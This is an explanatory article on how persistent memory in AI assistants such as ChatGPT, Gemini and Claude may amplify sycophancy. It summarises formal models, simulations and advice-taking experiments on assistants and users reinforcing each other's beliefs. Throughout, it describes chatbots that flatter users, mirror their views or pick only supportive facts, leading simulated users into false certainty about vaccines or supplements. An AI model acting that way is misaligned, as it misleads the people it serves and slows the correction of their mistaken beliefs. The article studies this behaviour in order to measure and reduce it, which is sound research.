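# Long-term memory in AI assistants and the mutual reinforcement of beliefs with users

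## How assistants remember users, and what drift toward agreement means

AI assistants such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude are chat programs that run on large language models, which compute a reply from the text they receive. The model itself carries nothing over from one conversation to the next, so until 2024 ChatGPT began each new chat with no information about the user except any standing instructions in the settings. OpenAI added a memory feature in April of that year, and its main competitors now have one too. Persistent memory is information about a user that an assistant keeps after a conversation ends and uses in later ones, such as the user's job, diet, unfinished projects or opinions.

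Memory saves users from repeating themselves, but it also allows something a user once said, right or wrong, to shape answers months later. Language models are already prone to sycophancy, meaning they agree with, flatter or mirror a user more than the evidence or the situation warrants. If memory strengthens this tendency, an assistant might agree with its user more and more over many sessions, and the two might reinforce each other's beliefs. Whether that happens depends partly on the memory mechanism, which is fairly simple.

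### From a remark to a later answer

Suppose trials of a supplement have found little benefit, but a user mentions to an assistant in March that it cured their migraines. In May the migraines are back, and the user asks in a new conversation which treatment to try.

The March conversation first goes through extraction, the step in which a memory system turns a conversation into short stored statements. A language model usually does this, following written instructions about what to look for. In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) used two weeks of real chats from 38 students. Their system processed each student's history in chunks of 5,000 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one) to produce a profile. Extraction can introduce errors by recording a user's claim as a fact. For the migraine user, it might store "User's migraines respond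 to the supplement" instead of "User says a supplement cured their migraines."

The system then stores the statement, which may outlast the conversation it came from. OpenAI's help page *Memory in ChatGPT* states that deleting a chat does not necessarily delete a saved memory created from it. Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context* explains that Claude's memory entries also remain after the original chat is deleted.

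Retrieval happens in May, when the system selects stored statements and adds them to the model's input with the new question. The sentence about the supplement becomes a line of text near the question about treatments, and the model computes its answer from all of the text together. The model itself need not have changed since March. Another user could ask the same model the same question and get a different answer because the inserted text is different.

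Behnam and Wang (2026), in *Causal Memory Policy*, write this chain down formally. An operation *O* (store, forget, merge two memories, or do nothing) changes the memory state *M*. For each query the retriever picks a subset *R* of that state, and the output *Y* depends on *R* and the query:

*O*ₜ → *M*ₜ₊₁ → *R*ₜ₊₁ → *Y*ₜ₊₁

There is no arrow from *M* straight to *Y*. A stored memory *m* can affect the answer to a query *q* only by way of retrieval, so its effect is a product:

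effect of *m* on *q* = P(the system retrieves *m* for *q*) × (change in the expected outcome once *m* is in the input)

A stored statement has no effect if it isn't retrieved, however much it would have swayed the model. On LongMemEval, a benchmark built from long chat histories, Behnam and Wang found that retrieval missed 54 percent of the memories needed to answer the questions. On a second benchmark, LoCoMo, it missed 67 percent. So the stored statement about the supplement may have no effect when the user asks about treatments. Some designs insert the same summary into every new conversation, which in effect sets the probability of retrieval to one.

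### What the main assistants keep

Assistants store information about users in several forms, and most products combine them. An assistant can keep the full chat history and search it, which preserves the March remark in the user's own words, including the hedges. It can keep saved statements, which are single sentences such as the one about the supplement. It can keep a memory profile, a summary of the user that goes into the assistant's input, where the remark might become "manages migraines with supplements". It can also keep inferred traits, which the user never stated, such as "prefers natural remedies" or "distrusts conventional medicine".

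Companies themselves describe errors in the traits their assistants infer about users. *Building Personal Intelligence* (Venkatachary, 2026) explains how Google connects Gemini to a user's mail, photos and other data, and lists known faults. One is "tunnel vision", where a user who likes coffee shops asks for a trip to Australia and gets an itinerary of coffee shops. Another is mistaking someone else's tastes for the user's, as when a user buys heavy metal tickets for a brother and then gets concert suggestions. The model also sometimes misses corrections, so a user who has said they don't usually eat steak may get a steakhouse recommendation a week later.

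ChatGPT has moved furthest from the simple list. Its 2024 version saved memories during the conversation and relied on strong cues, such as an instruction to remember something. In 2025 OpenAI added a background process that composes memories from past chats. OpenAI's *Dreaming* announced a stronger version in June 2026, which keeps revising a broader synthesis of what the user has said. Users can read and correct a summary of this synthesis, though the summary leaves some things out, and where the option exists they can go back to the older list. ChatGPT searches the history for context only when that seems likely to help. Even under the older system, users seldom chose what was saved. CJR's *Your Chatbot’s Memory of You Can Shape the Information You See* (2026) cites an audit in which ChatGPT had created 96 percent of its stored memories without being asked.

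Gemini's Memory setting uses past chats to generate what Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026) calls "personalised insights". Users can also give it standing instructions. In November 2026 Google began rolling out an editable summary that sorts personal details into categories such as work, relationships and interests (Keverenge, 2026, *Google rolls out Gemini Memory summary*). With the user's permission, Gemini can also draw on Gmail and Google Photos. These collections can be many times larger than even a million-token input, so the system has to select and condense their contents, which Venkatachary calls "context packing".

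Claude now saves short topic files while the user chats. Some Enterprise customers still have an older design, which rewrites one summary every 24 hours and supplies it to each new standalone conversation. On paid plans, users can also ask Claude to search their old chats.

The three products would treat the migraine remark differently. ChatGPT's memory can contain sensitive information if the user has shared it, and Gemini may use sensitive information from past chats. According to Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it*, Claude stores nothing about health, religion or politics by default, so it would not save the remark unless the user had turned on sensitive topics. The search feature works on the chats themselves, so Claude could presumably still find the old migraine conversation if the user asked. Anyone testing how memory affects health or political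 beliefs needs to check this setting first, because otherwise both conditions in the test may lack memory of these topics.

OpenAI says it evaluates whether ChatGPT's memory carries useful facts forward, follows the user's preferences, and stays current as time passes. An assistant could do well on all three and still tell the migraine user to go back to the supplement every time, and bringing up the supplement would even count as successful recall.

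### When agreement is a fault

Jain and colleagues split sycophancy into two forms, which can occur in the same answer. Agreement sycophancy is an overly affirming or flattering response that protects the user's good opinion of themselves. Perspective sycophancy is excessive mirroring of the user's viewpoint, and it can happen without praise. An assistant that answers the May question with "you clearly know your own body, so trust what worked" shows agreement sycophancy. If it lists four supplements and then describes prescription drugs mainly by their side effects, it shows perspective sycophancy, because it has adopted the user's outlook without endorsing anything.

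*Alignment Without Understanding* (Du, Xie and colleagues, 2025) classifies sycophancy differently, by whether the assistant validates a factual claim, a judgement or a feeling. It also separates sycophancy from hallucination, the production of content with no basis in reality or the available data. A sycophantic answer can be accurate. Every sentence about those four supplements could be true and still leave the user with a poor idea of the options. Empathy is also distinct from sycophancy, because an assistant that acknowledges how miserable migraines are has not yet agreed to anything.

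All these definitions depend on words like "excessive", so they need some account of how much agreement is right. Agreement is plainly warranted when the user is correct, or when the question concerns the user's own preferences, on which the user is the authority. If good trials had supported the supplement, recommending it would have been a good answer. A vegetarian who asks for meal ideas should get vegetarian ones. A migraine patient who hates needles has a good reason to hear about tablets first, although that preference doesn't affect whether a given tablet works.

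The migraine remark falls somewhere in between, because it is also evidence: the user took a supplement and felt better, which a careful doctor would want to know. The evidence is weak, since migraines come and go and people tend to start a remedy when their symptoms are worst, and the return of the headaches in May counts against "cured". An assistant uses the memory properly if it mentions the supplement, explains these limits and then discusses better-supported treatments. It is sycophantic only if memory moves its answer further toward the user's view than the remembered fact justifies, so a difference between its answers with and without memory isn't enough to show sycophancy.

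Researchers need a standard for judging that. For the agreement form, Jain and colleagues took ten scenarios from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, choosing cases in which the community had decided that they had. They counted a response as sycophantic if it didn't even hint that the person was at fault. This standard is crude, but it is independent of the user. They had nothing comparable for the perspective form. Participants rated how closely political explanations matched their own views, and the researchers acknowledge that calling a match "excessive" is a normative judgement. Some people would consider a close match desirable. CJR quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as saying that a user who wants a conservative assistant should get one, and that "it should reflect you."

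### Three claims that sound alike

CJR's article begins with the comparison by Jain and colleagues, in which assistants with a user's context were often more sycophantic than assistants without it. It ends with a warning from Rafael Batista and Thomas Griffiths of Princeton University about a feedback loop in which users grow "increasingly confident in their misconceptions". Both points may be right, but the comparison didn't track users' confidence. Discussions of memory and sycophancy often move in this way between three claims without distinguishing them, though each needs different evidence.

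The weakest of these is a level effect, in which an assistant agrees with the user without good reason more often when it has memory than when it doesn't, measured at one point in time. To test for one in the migraine case, a researcher would ask the same assistant the May question many times, include the stored remark in half the trials, and compare how often each half produces a recommendation of the supplement with no caveat. Jain and colleagues ran this type of comparison and found that adding a memory profile raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's rate of agreement sycophancy by 45 percentage points but did not significantly change GPT 5.1's.

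Drift toward agreement is a rise in unwarranted agreement as sessions with the same user accumulate. To measure it, a researcher asks equivalent questions at several points, such as after two, six and twelve sessions. Suppose *A*(*n*) is the share of unwarranted agreement after *n* sessions with memory on, and *B*(*n*) is the share with memory off. A level effect means that *A*(*n*) is greater than *B*(*n*) at some chosen *n*, while drift means that *A*(*n*) rises as *n* grows. To attribute the rise to memory, the researcher must also show that the gap between *A*(*n*) and *B*(*n*) widens, because a company might replace the model halfway through and make everyone's assistant more agreeable at once. Even a widening gap doesn't show what in the memory is responsible. Jain and colleagues found that some models became more agreeable after long stretches of unrelated synthetic chat, so length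 alone may account for part of the increase.

A level effect can exist without drift. The sentence about the supplement might have as much influence the first time it enters the input as it does a year later. There are reasons to expect drift, though. Each time the user brings up the supplement, the system may store another statement about it, which makes retrieving at least one more likely, and a profile might change from "has tried" to "relies on". But memory can also lower *A*(*n*). If the user mentions in May that the headaches have returned, a system that keeps its summary current could replace "cured" with something closer to the truth.

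Mutual reinforcement is a loop in which the user's belief moves the assistant's answers and those answers strengthen the user's belief. Transcripts of the assistant's answers can't establish it, however many sessions they cover, because they don't show how the user's belief changes. Someone also has to ask the user in each session how confident they are that the supplement works. The invented figures below show how the patterns can occur separately. The first three columns give the share of answers that recommend the supplement with no caveat, and the last gives the user's confidence out of 100.

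| Pattern | Memory off, any session | Memory on, session 2 | Memory on, session 12 | User's confidence, session 2 to session 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level effect only | 20% | 50% | 50% | 70 to 70 |
| Drift, belief unmoved | 20% | 30% | 60% | 70 to 70 |
| Drift, belief rising | 20% | 30% | 60% | 70 to 90 |

In the middle row, the assistant grows steadily more agreeable and the user ignores it. Only the bottom row looks like mutual reinforcement, but the figures don't prove it. Perhaps the user had a good few months and credited the supplement, and the assistant's answers followed. To rule that out, a study would have to randomly assign users to an assistant with or without memory and compare how much their confidence rose. It would also have to show that a user who has become surer says so in the next session, that the system stores the stronger claim, and that the next answer shifts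 again because of it. If the assistant keeps working from the same sentence it stored in March, it may well persuade the user, but the reinforcement isn't mutual because the user's growing confidence doesn't change the assistant's answers.

The assistant can do harm even if the user's confidence doesn't rise. Suppose it falls from 70 to 60 over the year, when an independent adviser would have brought it down to 30. A study that measured only amplification, a belief becoming stronger or more extreme than it was at the start, would show the user slowly changing their mind. Comparison with the independent adviser reveals slowed correction, a mistaken belief fading more slowly than it otherwise would have. For someone with untreated migraines, that delay may be what matters.

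## Models and simulations of beliefs passing back and forth

The same assistant could strengthen one user's mistaken belief but only slow another user's recovery from it, depending on what each does with the answers. Two small models with invented numbers illustrate how this could happen. In each model, a session is a single exchange in which the user's view shapes the assistant's answer, and the answer then shifts the user's view.

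### Adding and averaging

Suppose the migraine user thinks it 60 percent likely that the supplement works. The arithmetic is easiest in log-odds, because independent pieces of evidence add up on that scale. Log-odds are the natural logarithm of the chance that a belief is true divided by the chance that it is false. A 50 percent belief has log-odds of 0, and the user's 60 percent belief has log-odds of about 0.41.

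The adding user treats each answer as a new piece of evidence. Call the user's current log-odds *L*. Memory makes the answer lean the same way by *m*·*L*, where *m* runs from 0 (no echo of the user) to 1 (a full echo), and the user gives that lean a weight *w* for trust. A session changes the belief like this:

*L* → *L* + *w*·*m*·*L*

With *w* = 0.4 and *m* = 0.5, every session multiplies *L* by 1.2. The user is 73 percent sure after five sessions and about 92 percent sure after ten, although nobody has learned anything about the supplement. Whether confidence rises or falls depends only on whether the user starts above or below 50 percent. Someone who began at 40 percent would be down to about 8 percent after ten sessions.

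Part of this rise depends on the system updating its profile of the user. If the system stores the 60 percent opinion in the first session and never revises it, each answer adds the same amount, and the user reaches 77 percent after ten sessions. The rest of the climb to 92 percent comes from mutual reinforcement, because the user grows surer and the system stores the stronger claim. Freezing the profile would therefore weaken the amplification in this model but not stop it.

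An assistant usually also contributes some evidence of its own. Suppose each answer includes a little real evidence against the supplement, worth −0.1 in log-odds. The model now has a tipping point at about 62 percent. A user who starts at 60 percent falls to 48 percent after ten sessions, while one who starts at 70 percent climbs to 93 percent on the same evidence. Averaging the two would show a modest rise and hide the fact that they moved in opposite directions.

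The averaging user works with a quantity instead of a probability. Say this user believes the supplement prevents 50 percent of their migraines, when the best evidence suggests 10 percent. An assistant without memory answers "10 percent", and memory slides that answer a fraction *m* of the way toward the user's own figure. The user then moves a share *w* of the distance toward the answer. (Psychologists call this share the weight of advice.) Each session changes the remaining error like this:

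error → error × [1 − *w*(1 − *m*)]

With *w* = 0.3 and no echo, about 3 percent of the error is left after ten sessions, and the user's estimate has fallen to about 11 percent. With *m* = 0.8, about 54 percent of the error is left and the estimate is still near 32 percent. The user takes two sessions to lose half the error with no echo, and eleven with *m* = 0.8.

The averaging user never moves further from the truth, however strong the echo, because an average of two figures can't lie outside them. So the same memory effect amplifies one user's belief and slows the correction of the other's.

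Adding evidence is correct when the sources are independent. If two doctors examine a patient separately, starting from even odds, and each arrives at 70 percent, their combined evidence supports about 84 percent. Averaging is reasonable for combining two rough estimates of the same number. Both users go wrong by overlooking that the assistant's answer partly copies their own view. Someone who knew *m*, the strength of the echo, could undo the copying. If *m* is 0.8, the user's own figure is 50 percent and the answer is 42 percent, the assistant's unslanted figure must have been 10 percent.

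### Counting one's own opinion twice

A user who adds the assistant's view to their own as independent evidence, when it partly repeats what they already said or believed, is making a mistake economists call correlation neglect. In *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation*, Enke and Zimmermann (2019) showed experimentally that many people make this mistake even when they have all the information they need to avoid it.

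Their participants guessed how many items were in an imaginary container, and accurate guesses earned more. Four computers each produced a noisy estimate. One group saw all four. The other group saw computer A's estimate and then three reports, each of which averaged A's estimate with that of one other computer. Enke and Zimmermann give an example in which the four estimates were 12, 9, 10 and 0, so that the second group saw 12, 10.5, 11 and 6. A participant who works back to the original estimates and averages them gets 7.75. One who averages the numbers on the screen gets about 9.9, because A's high estimate counts several times over. (The true number was 10, so in this round the mistake happened to help.)

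Enke and Zimmermann scored each participant from 0 (fully corrected for the overlap) to 1 (ignored it). The median was 0.68 in the group with overlapping reports and 0.05 in the other group. Tripling the stakes barely changed the scores, and participants didn't improve over ten rounds. When the researchers sorted them statistically into three types, about 14 percent were close to 0, 69 percent clustered around 0.83, and the rest were erratic. In a simplified version of the task, the median fell to zero.

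That last result matters for assistants because the overlap can be easy or hard to see. A user can easily tell where an idea came from if the answer opens by reminding them that they once praised the supplement. But if the stored remark has only changed which treatments the assistant lists first, the user would have to guess that memory played any part, whereas Enke and Zimmermann's participants knew how the reports overlapped.

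*A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) models how the value of AI advice is affected by correlation neglect, in which people double-count information they share with the AI. The effect depends on the AI's capability and on the overlap, the share of the AI's information that the person already has. When overlap is low, advice helps even people who double-count. When it is intermediate, advice from a weak AI makes their decisions worse, and only a sufficiently capable AI improves them. When overlap is high, the best arrangement is for the person to decide alone if the AI is weak, and for the AI to decide alone if it is capable enough.

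Amin and colleagues treat overlap as a roughly stable feature of a field such as medicine, where doctor and machine may both have seen the same test results. Persistent memory would add a second source of overlap, the user's own statements, which could grow with every session. These statements are also less reliable than test results, since a user's remark that a supplement "cured" their migraines may be mistaken from the start.

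### How much echo it takes

The adding user has an unrealistic feature. Any echo, however faint, eventually leads to near-certainty. Ghosh, Bhattacharya and Chakrabarti (2026), in *Escape from Delusional Echo Trap*, have a closely related model without this problem. They also track a belief in log-odds, *H*, and their feedback strength *a* is a product of two gains: how far the assistant echoes the user, and how far the user enjoys the flattery. They add a pull back toward the user's baseline view. In the simplest case, where the baseline is 50 percent, the belief changes at the rate

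d*H*/d*t* = *a*·*H* − 2*r*·sinh(*H*)

where *r* sets the strength of the pull. The hyperbolic sine, sinh, is close to *H* for weak beliefs and grows exponentially for strong ones, so the pull always wins in the end. If *a* is below 2*r*, it wins immediately and the user drifts back to 50 percent. Above that threshold, 50 percent becomes unstable, and the smallest initial lean grows until the pull catches up with it. With *r* = 0.5 the threshold is *a* = 1. Solving the equation for *a* = 1.5 gives a belief that settles at about 83 percent, or at 17 percent if the user leaned the other way, and at *a* = 2 the figures are about 90 and 10.

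Ghosh and colleagues chose these values by hand, so the values don't show where the threshold lies for real people. If there is one, a small increase in echo might have no effect on most users but a large effect on the few who were already close to it. In their model, outside evidence can also break the trap if it is strong enough, while evidence that the assistant picks to suit the user acts as extra feedback and strengthens the trap.

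### A rational user and a flattering chatbot

A user can fall into correlation neglect while reasoning flawlessly from one wrong assumption about the source. In *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026) built their model around such a user. A Bayesian revises beliefs exactly as probability theory prescribes, given their assumptions.

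The user is unsure about a yes-or-no question, such as whether vaccines are safe, and begins at 50 percent. Each round of conversation has four steps:

1. The user voices an opinion, picked at random in proportion to her belief. If she is 70 percent sure that vaccines are dangerous, she says so in 70 percent of rounds and argues the other side in the rest.
2. The chatbot privately collects two facts. Each has a 60 percent chance of favouring the truth and a 40 percent chance of favouring the falsehood.
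3. The chatbot chooses what to report. With probability 1 − π it is impartial and reports one of the two facts at random. With probability π it is sycophantic and reports whatever will most increase her confidence in the opinion she has just voiced, whether or not it is true.
4. The user updates her belief, on the assumption that the chatbot is always impartial.

Suppose a user has said that she's worried about the flu shot. The day's facts are a study that found no link between vaccines and autism, and a report of a child's severe allergic reaction. An impartial chatbot mentions either one, while a sycophantic chatbot mentions the allergic reaction or falsely claims that the study found a link.

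The chatbot supports whichever opinion the user voices and isn't trying to persuade her of anything in particular, so any lasting conviction comes from the exchange itself. Chandra and colleagues call it a delusional spiral when her confidence in the falsehood rises over the conversation, and a catastrophic one when it reaches 99 percent within 100 rounds. They simulated 10,000 conversations at each of eleven values of π.

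Their settings are simple enough to follow by hand. Because she takes every reply for a random fact, each one multiplies her odds by 1.5 in one direction or the other. Starting from 50 percent, she reaches 99 percent confidence in the falsehood once the replies favouring it outnumber the rest by twelve. With an impartial chatbot, that takes a run of bad luck that occurs in fewer than 1 percent of conversations. With a sycophantic one, the mix of replies depends on what she already believes. If *p* is her confidence in the falsehood, the share of replies that favour it is

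π·*p* + (1 − π) × 0.4

When this share passes one half, the conversation as a whole starts to push her toward the falsehood. At π = 0.5, that happens once *p* exceeds 60 percent. A single misleading reply brings her to that threshold, and a second takes her past it. At π = 0.8, the threshold is 52.5 percent. Below about π = 0.17 there is no threshold, and she tends toward the truth whatever she believes. But while her confidence in the falsehood is above 40 percent, she does so more slowly than with an impartial chatbot, which leaves more room for bad luck to mislead her.

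The simulation results are consistent with this. Even at π = 0.1, catastrophic spirals were significantly more common than with an impartial chatbot, and they became more frequent as π rose. At π = 1, where the replies contain no information about the world, half of the conversations ended in one. For comparison, Chandra and colleagues cite a 2025 estimate that put sycophancy in leading models at 50 to 70 percent. They also simulated a chatbot that made up facts at random, regardless of the user's opinion. It caused spirals too, but significantly fewer at every value of π above zero, so the feedback causes harm beyond that caused by false information alone.

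Chandra and colleagues tried two seemingly obvious remedies, first separately and then together. They forbade the chatbot to say anything false, and they warned the user.

| | User assumes the chatbot is impartial | User suspects sycophancy |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot can invent facts | Spirals above the impartial baseline from π = 0.1, reaching half of conversations at π = 1 | Far fewer, but above the baseline from π = 0.1 to 0.5; declining from 0.6 |
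| Chatbot reports only true facts | Fewer, but above the baseline from π = 0.1 | Fewer again, but above the baseline from π = 0.2 |

A chatbot that never lies can still reinforce a false belief by choosing which facts to report. Suppose it has two facts available for each reply and always picks one that supports the user's stated view if it can. At least one of the two favours the falsehood 64 percent of the time, so a user who voices the falsehood hears support for it in 64 percent of replies, compared with 40 percent from an impartial chatbot. When she voices the truth, she hears support for the falsehood in only 16 percent. For a user at 50 percent confidence, these rates average out to the impartial chatbot's 40 percent. But if chance takes her past about 71 percent confidence in the falsehood, most of what she hears will support it. She is misled even though every statement is true,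 because she treats the selected facts as a fair sample. Batista and Griffiths describe a similar circularity in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026), in which the assistant draws its examples from the user's own hypothesis.

The warned user knows how a sycophantic chatbot picks its replies, but not how often this one is being sycophantic (π). She starts by treating every value of π as equally likely, then estimates π and the truth about vaccines together. If the chatbot flatters her constantly, she soon notices that its replies follow her opinions and stops learning from it, which is why spirals decline at high values of π. A moderately sycophantic chatbot is more dangerous to her because she rightly concludes that some of its replies are informative but can't tell which ones. Flattery is even harder to recognise when the chatbot selects true facts, and this caused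 more spirals in the warned user than inventing facts did.

Chandra and colleagues compare this to a result in economics called Bayesian persuasion, in which a prosecutor can raise the conviction rate by choosing what evidence to gather, even when the judge knows the strategy. The effect is limited, because a Bayesian who understands her source can't often be 99 percent sure and wrong. For the warned user, a standard bound puts catastrophic spirals at no more than one conversation in 99, averaged over the levels of sycophancy she initially considered possible. The bound doesn't apply to a user who wrongly trusts the chatbot. In this model, then, warnings remove most of the risk, and the small risk that remains matters mainly because so many people use chatbots.

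The chatbot in these simulations has no persistent memory and responds only to the opinion the user voices in the current round. This gives her some protection, because when she voices the true opinion, the chatbot's agreement moves her back toward it. An assistant that responded to a stored opinion instead could remove those corrections. If every reply supported a recorded falsehood, her confidence in it would rise from 50 to 99 percent in twelve rounds. Chandra and colleagues didn't simulate this case, and it is probably the most useful extension of their model for studying memory.

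### Users who expect to be flattered

*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) reports a much more reassuring experimental result, that sycophantic advice drew people with opposite leanings closer together. An appendix sets out a model meant to explain it.

Two users disagree about some quantity. Say one expects the supplement to prevent five migraines a year, and the other expects it to cause five more, so the gap between them is ten. The assistant has an imperfect but honest estimate, *s*. It wants to please each user and dislikes misreporting what it knows, and the best compromise between the two is to shift its estimate by a fixed amount β in the direction the user already leans:

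answer = *s* + β (for a user who leans up) or *s* − β (for a user who leans down)

The users don't know β exactly, but they know its average, β̄, from experience. Each of them subtracts β̄ from the slant and then moves a share *w* of the way toward the corrected answer. Advice therefore changes the gap between them by

*w* × [2(β − β̄) − gap]

If the assistant is exactly as sycophantic as the two users expect, β and β̄ cancel. With *w* = 0.4, the gap between them then shrinks from ten migraines to six, and doubling both the actual and expected sycophancy wouldn't change that. Sycophancy affects the gap only when it is unexpected. If the users expect a slant of two migraines and get four, the gap shrinks to 7.6. If they are naive and expect none, the same slant of four leaves a gap of 9.2. The advice pushes the two users further apart only if the slant exceeds their expectations by more than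 half the original gap, which here is five migraines.

In this model, a rational user lowers *w* when the assistant's honest estimate is noisy, and also when its sycophancy is hard to predict. Suppose the user's own uncertainty has a variance of 1 and the noise in the assistant's estimate has a variance of 0.5. If the flattery is perfectly predictable, *w* is about 0.67. If the flattery has a variance of 1, *w* drops to 0.4. Expecting flattery keeps the user from being misled on average, but with a lower *w* they learn less from each answer, which slows correction.

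### Why the two models disagree

Some of the disagreement arises because the papers use different measures. Conlon and Schwardmann predict the average gap between users, while Chandra and colleagues count the conversations that end very badly. Both results can be true, because a catastrophe in one conversation out of a hundred would hardly change an average. In the simulations by Chandra and colleagues, warned users also do fairly well on average, moving toward the truth when sycophancy is low and staying near 50 percent when it is high.

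More importantly, the two models differ in how flattery changes an answer. Conlon and Schwardmann's assistant always reports its honest estimate plus a slant, so a user who removes the slant still has the information. In the other model, a sycophantic reply replaces an impartial one, and discounting the reply cannot recover a fact that the chatbot left out. Real assistants do both. They might slant an answer by saying the supplement "may well help, although trials have been disappointing", or remove the information by never mentioning the trials.

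The models also treat repetition differently. In Conlon and Schwardmann's model, users consult the assistant once, and the size of its slant doesn't depend on how sure they are. If a user who underestimated the slant kept coming back, their belief would approach the slanted answer and stop there. Chandra and colleagues' model runs for 100 rounds, and a user who becomes surer of a falsehood voices it more often and so hears more support for it.

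Memory could undermine both reassuring assumptions. A profile that changes from "has tried supplements" to "relies on supplements" might make the slant grow with the user's conviction. Users would also have to keep updating their expectations. Someone who has learned roughly how much an assistant flatters people in general may not notice that it has begun to flatter them more, and in Conlon and Schwardmann's formula the harm comes from the difference between β and β̄. Testing this would require asking users several times over some months how much they think the assistant favors their views, and comparing their answers with how much it actually does.

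### A simulated conversation about a missed lunch

None of these models uses a language model, but Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2025) simulated whole conversations with one in *Technological folie à deux*. Separate copies of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, played the user and the chatbot. *Folie à deux* is a psychiatric term for a delusion that two people share and reinforce in each other.

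The researchers instructed the simulated users to show varying degrees of paranoia, and gave each chatbot one of six personas, from inquisitive to paranoia-reinforcing. They ran ten conversations of ten turns for each pairing of user and chatbot, 300 in all. In the published example, the user opens by saying their team didn't invite them to lunch, and asks whether this was deliberate. Another copy of GPT-4o-mini rated the paranoia in every message from 1 to 10.

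Dohnány and colleagues then tested whether one side's rating predicted the other's next message, controlling for the pairing, the stage of the conversation and each speaker's own previous rating. It did in both directions, with a coefficient of 0.450 from user to chatbot and 0.374 from chatbot to user. *The Dynamics of Delusion* (2026) reports two-way influence in real chats as well.

A user and a chatbot can strongly influence each other's paranoia while both become less paranoid over the conversation. If an extra point of paranoia in the user's message adds 0.45 points to the chatbot's reply, and each point in the reply adds 0.374 to the user's next message, the original point comes back as about 0.17. Whether paranoia grows also depends on how much each speaker carries over from their own earlier messages.

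A more basic problem is that a language model playing a paranoid person continues the text in keeping with what came before, the same tendency that makes a chatbot follow its user. The two coefficients may therefore both measure the same property of GPT-4o-mini. A person left out of lunch can ask a colleague about it, get an invitation the following week, or find the chatbot's agreement a little creepy and close the window. The simulated user has only the conversation to go on, and its paranoia is a rating of its sentences, with no underlying belief that researchers could check against later behavior. Dohnány and colleagues say that simulated users limit what the study can show about human thinking, and they present it mainly as evidence of how GPT-4o-mini adapts to paranoia.

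The study doesn't test for drift toward agreement across sessions either. Each simulation is a single short conversation, and the chatbot personas represent behaviour that might develop over a longer acquaintance. The researchers therefore built in the change that a study of memory would need to observe. Simulated users can still help researchers study the assistant's half of the loop. A researcher can give an assistant hundreds of versions of a scripted user history and measure how far its answers follow them to estimate *m*. Estimating *w*, the trust a person places in those answers, requires experiments with people.

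## Experiments on how people weigh advice

Psychologists were measuring *w* long before ChatGPT appeared. Their standard experiment, the judge-advisor design, has three steps: a participant makes a first estimate, sees an adviser's estimate, and then gives a final one. Yaniv (2004), in *Receiving Other People's Advice*, asked undergraduates for the dates of historical events, such as the year the Suez Canal opened. A student who had guessed 1905 might learn that "advisor K" had said 1830, and could then answer again. (The canal opened in 1869, so splitting the difference would have worked well.)

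The three answers give the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Suppose someone's first estimate is 100, the advice is 140, and the final estimate is 112. They moved 12 of a possible 40, so the weight is 0.3. A weight of 0 means they ignored the advice, 1 means they adopted it, and 0.5 means they averaged the two figures. Himmelstein and Budescu (2022) give 0.2 to 0.3 as the usual average, so the averaging user's *w* of 0.3 was realistic, if slightly high.

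### How much people move

*Advice Taking in Decision Making* (Yaniv and Kleinberger, 2000) reports three studies which found that people give advice less weight than their own opinion. Participants could tell good advice from poor, but discounted both. Advisers acquired reputations quickly, and a good reputation seemed easier to lose than to gain.

In Yaniv's first experiment in 2004, this discounting reduced accuracy only slightly. Thirty students answered 15 questions, with a bonus for each accurate final answer. The advice came from randomly chosen students in an earlier study, who were about as accurate as the participants. Participants gave the advice an average weight of 0.27, and 28 of the 30 averaged below 0.5. Even so, their typical error fell from 56 years to 45. Yaniv calculated that the best weights would have averaged 0.44, but adding the missing 0.17 to every weight would have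 improved accuracy only slightly. Most of the benefit came from considering a second opinion at all. A user who gives an independent answer too little weight therefore loses less accuracy than one might expect, but users don't get a second opinion when an assistant repeats their own belief back to them.

Yaniv argues that people give advice less weight than their own opinion because they know the reasons for their own opinion but not for the adviser's. Students who knew more history, and so presumably had more reasons for their opinions, gave the advice a weight of 0.20, compared with 0.33 among those who knew less.

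Two further experiments varied the distance between the advice and the participant's first estimate. In one, a computer picked real estimates that were on average 24, 50 or 94 years from the participant's own. In the other, it shifted the participant's own estimate up or down by a fixed number of years, from 15 to 75.

| Source of the advice | Participants | Near | Intermediate | Far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
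| Other people's estimates | Better informed | 0.33 | 0.27 | 0.17 |
| Other people's estimates | Less informed | 0.44 | 0.53 | 0.49 |
| Participant's own estimate, shifted | Better informed | 0.31 | 0.28 | 0.23 |
| Participant's own estimate, shifted | Less informed | 0.38 | 0.34 | 0.30 |

In both experiments, better-informed participants discounted advice more when it was far from their own estimates. Less-informed participants did so only when the computer generated the advice from their own estimates.

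The results don't justify having assistants meet their users partway, even though people may dismiss an answer that is too far from what they believe. Take the averaging user, who starts at 50 percent and hears "10 percent" from an independent assistant or "42 percent" from one with a strong echo. With the better-informed weights from the first of these experiments, the user would move to about 43 percent after the distant answer and only to 47 after the close one. With the less-informed weights, the figures are about 30 and 46. Weights for historical dates may not apply to migraines, but the closer answer would need about five times the weight of the distant one to move the user as far.

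The experiment with shifted estimates is also the closest in this older work to an assistant that echoes its user. The computer made the advice by shifting each participant's own answer, so the advice added no knowledge about history. None of the participants noticed, and they gave it weights between 0.23 and 0.38. Their average error fell only from 65.6 years to 63.4, whereas advice from real people had cut error by about 20 percent. The comparison with an assistant is imperfect because half of the shifts pointed away from the truth and some were large, while an assistant's echo would stay close to the user's view.

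### When the adviser already agrees

The weight of advice is undefined when the advice equals the first estimate, because the formula then divides by zero. This would have happened in the worked example if the adviser had said 100 instead of 140. The weight also becomes erratic when the advice is close to the first estimate. Someone who says 100, hears 101 and settles on 102 has a weight of 2, which probably reflects only a small change of mind.

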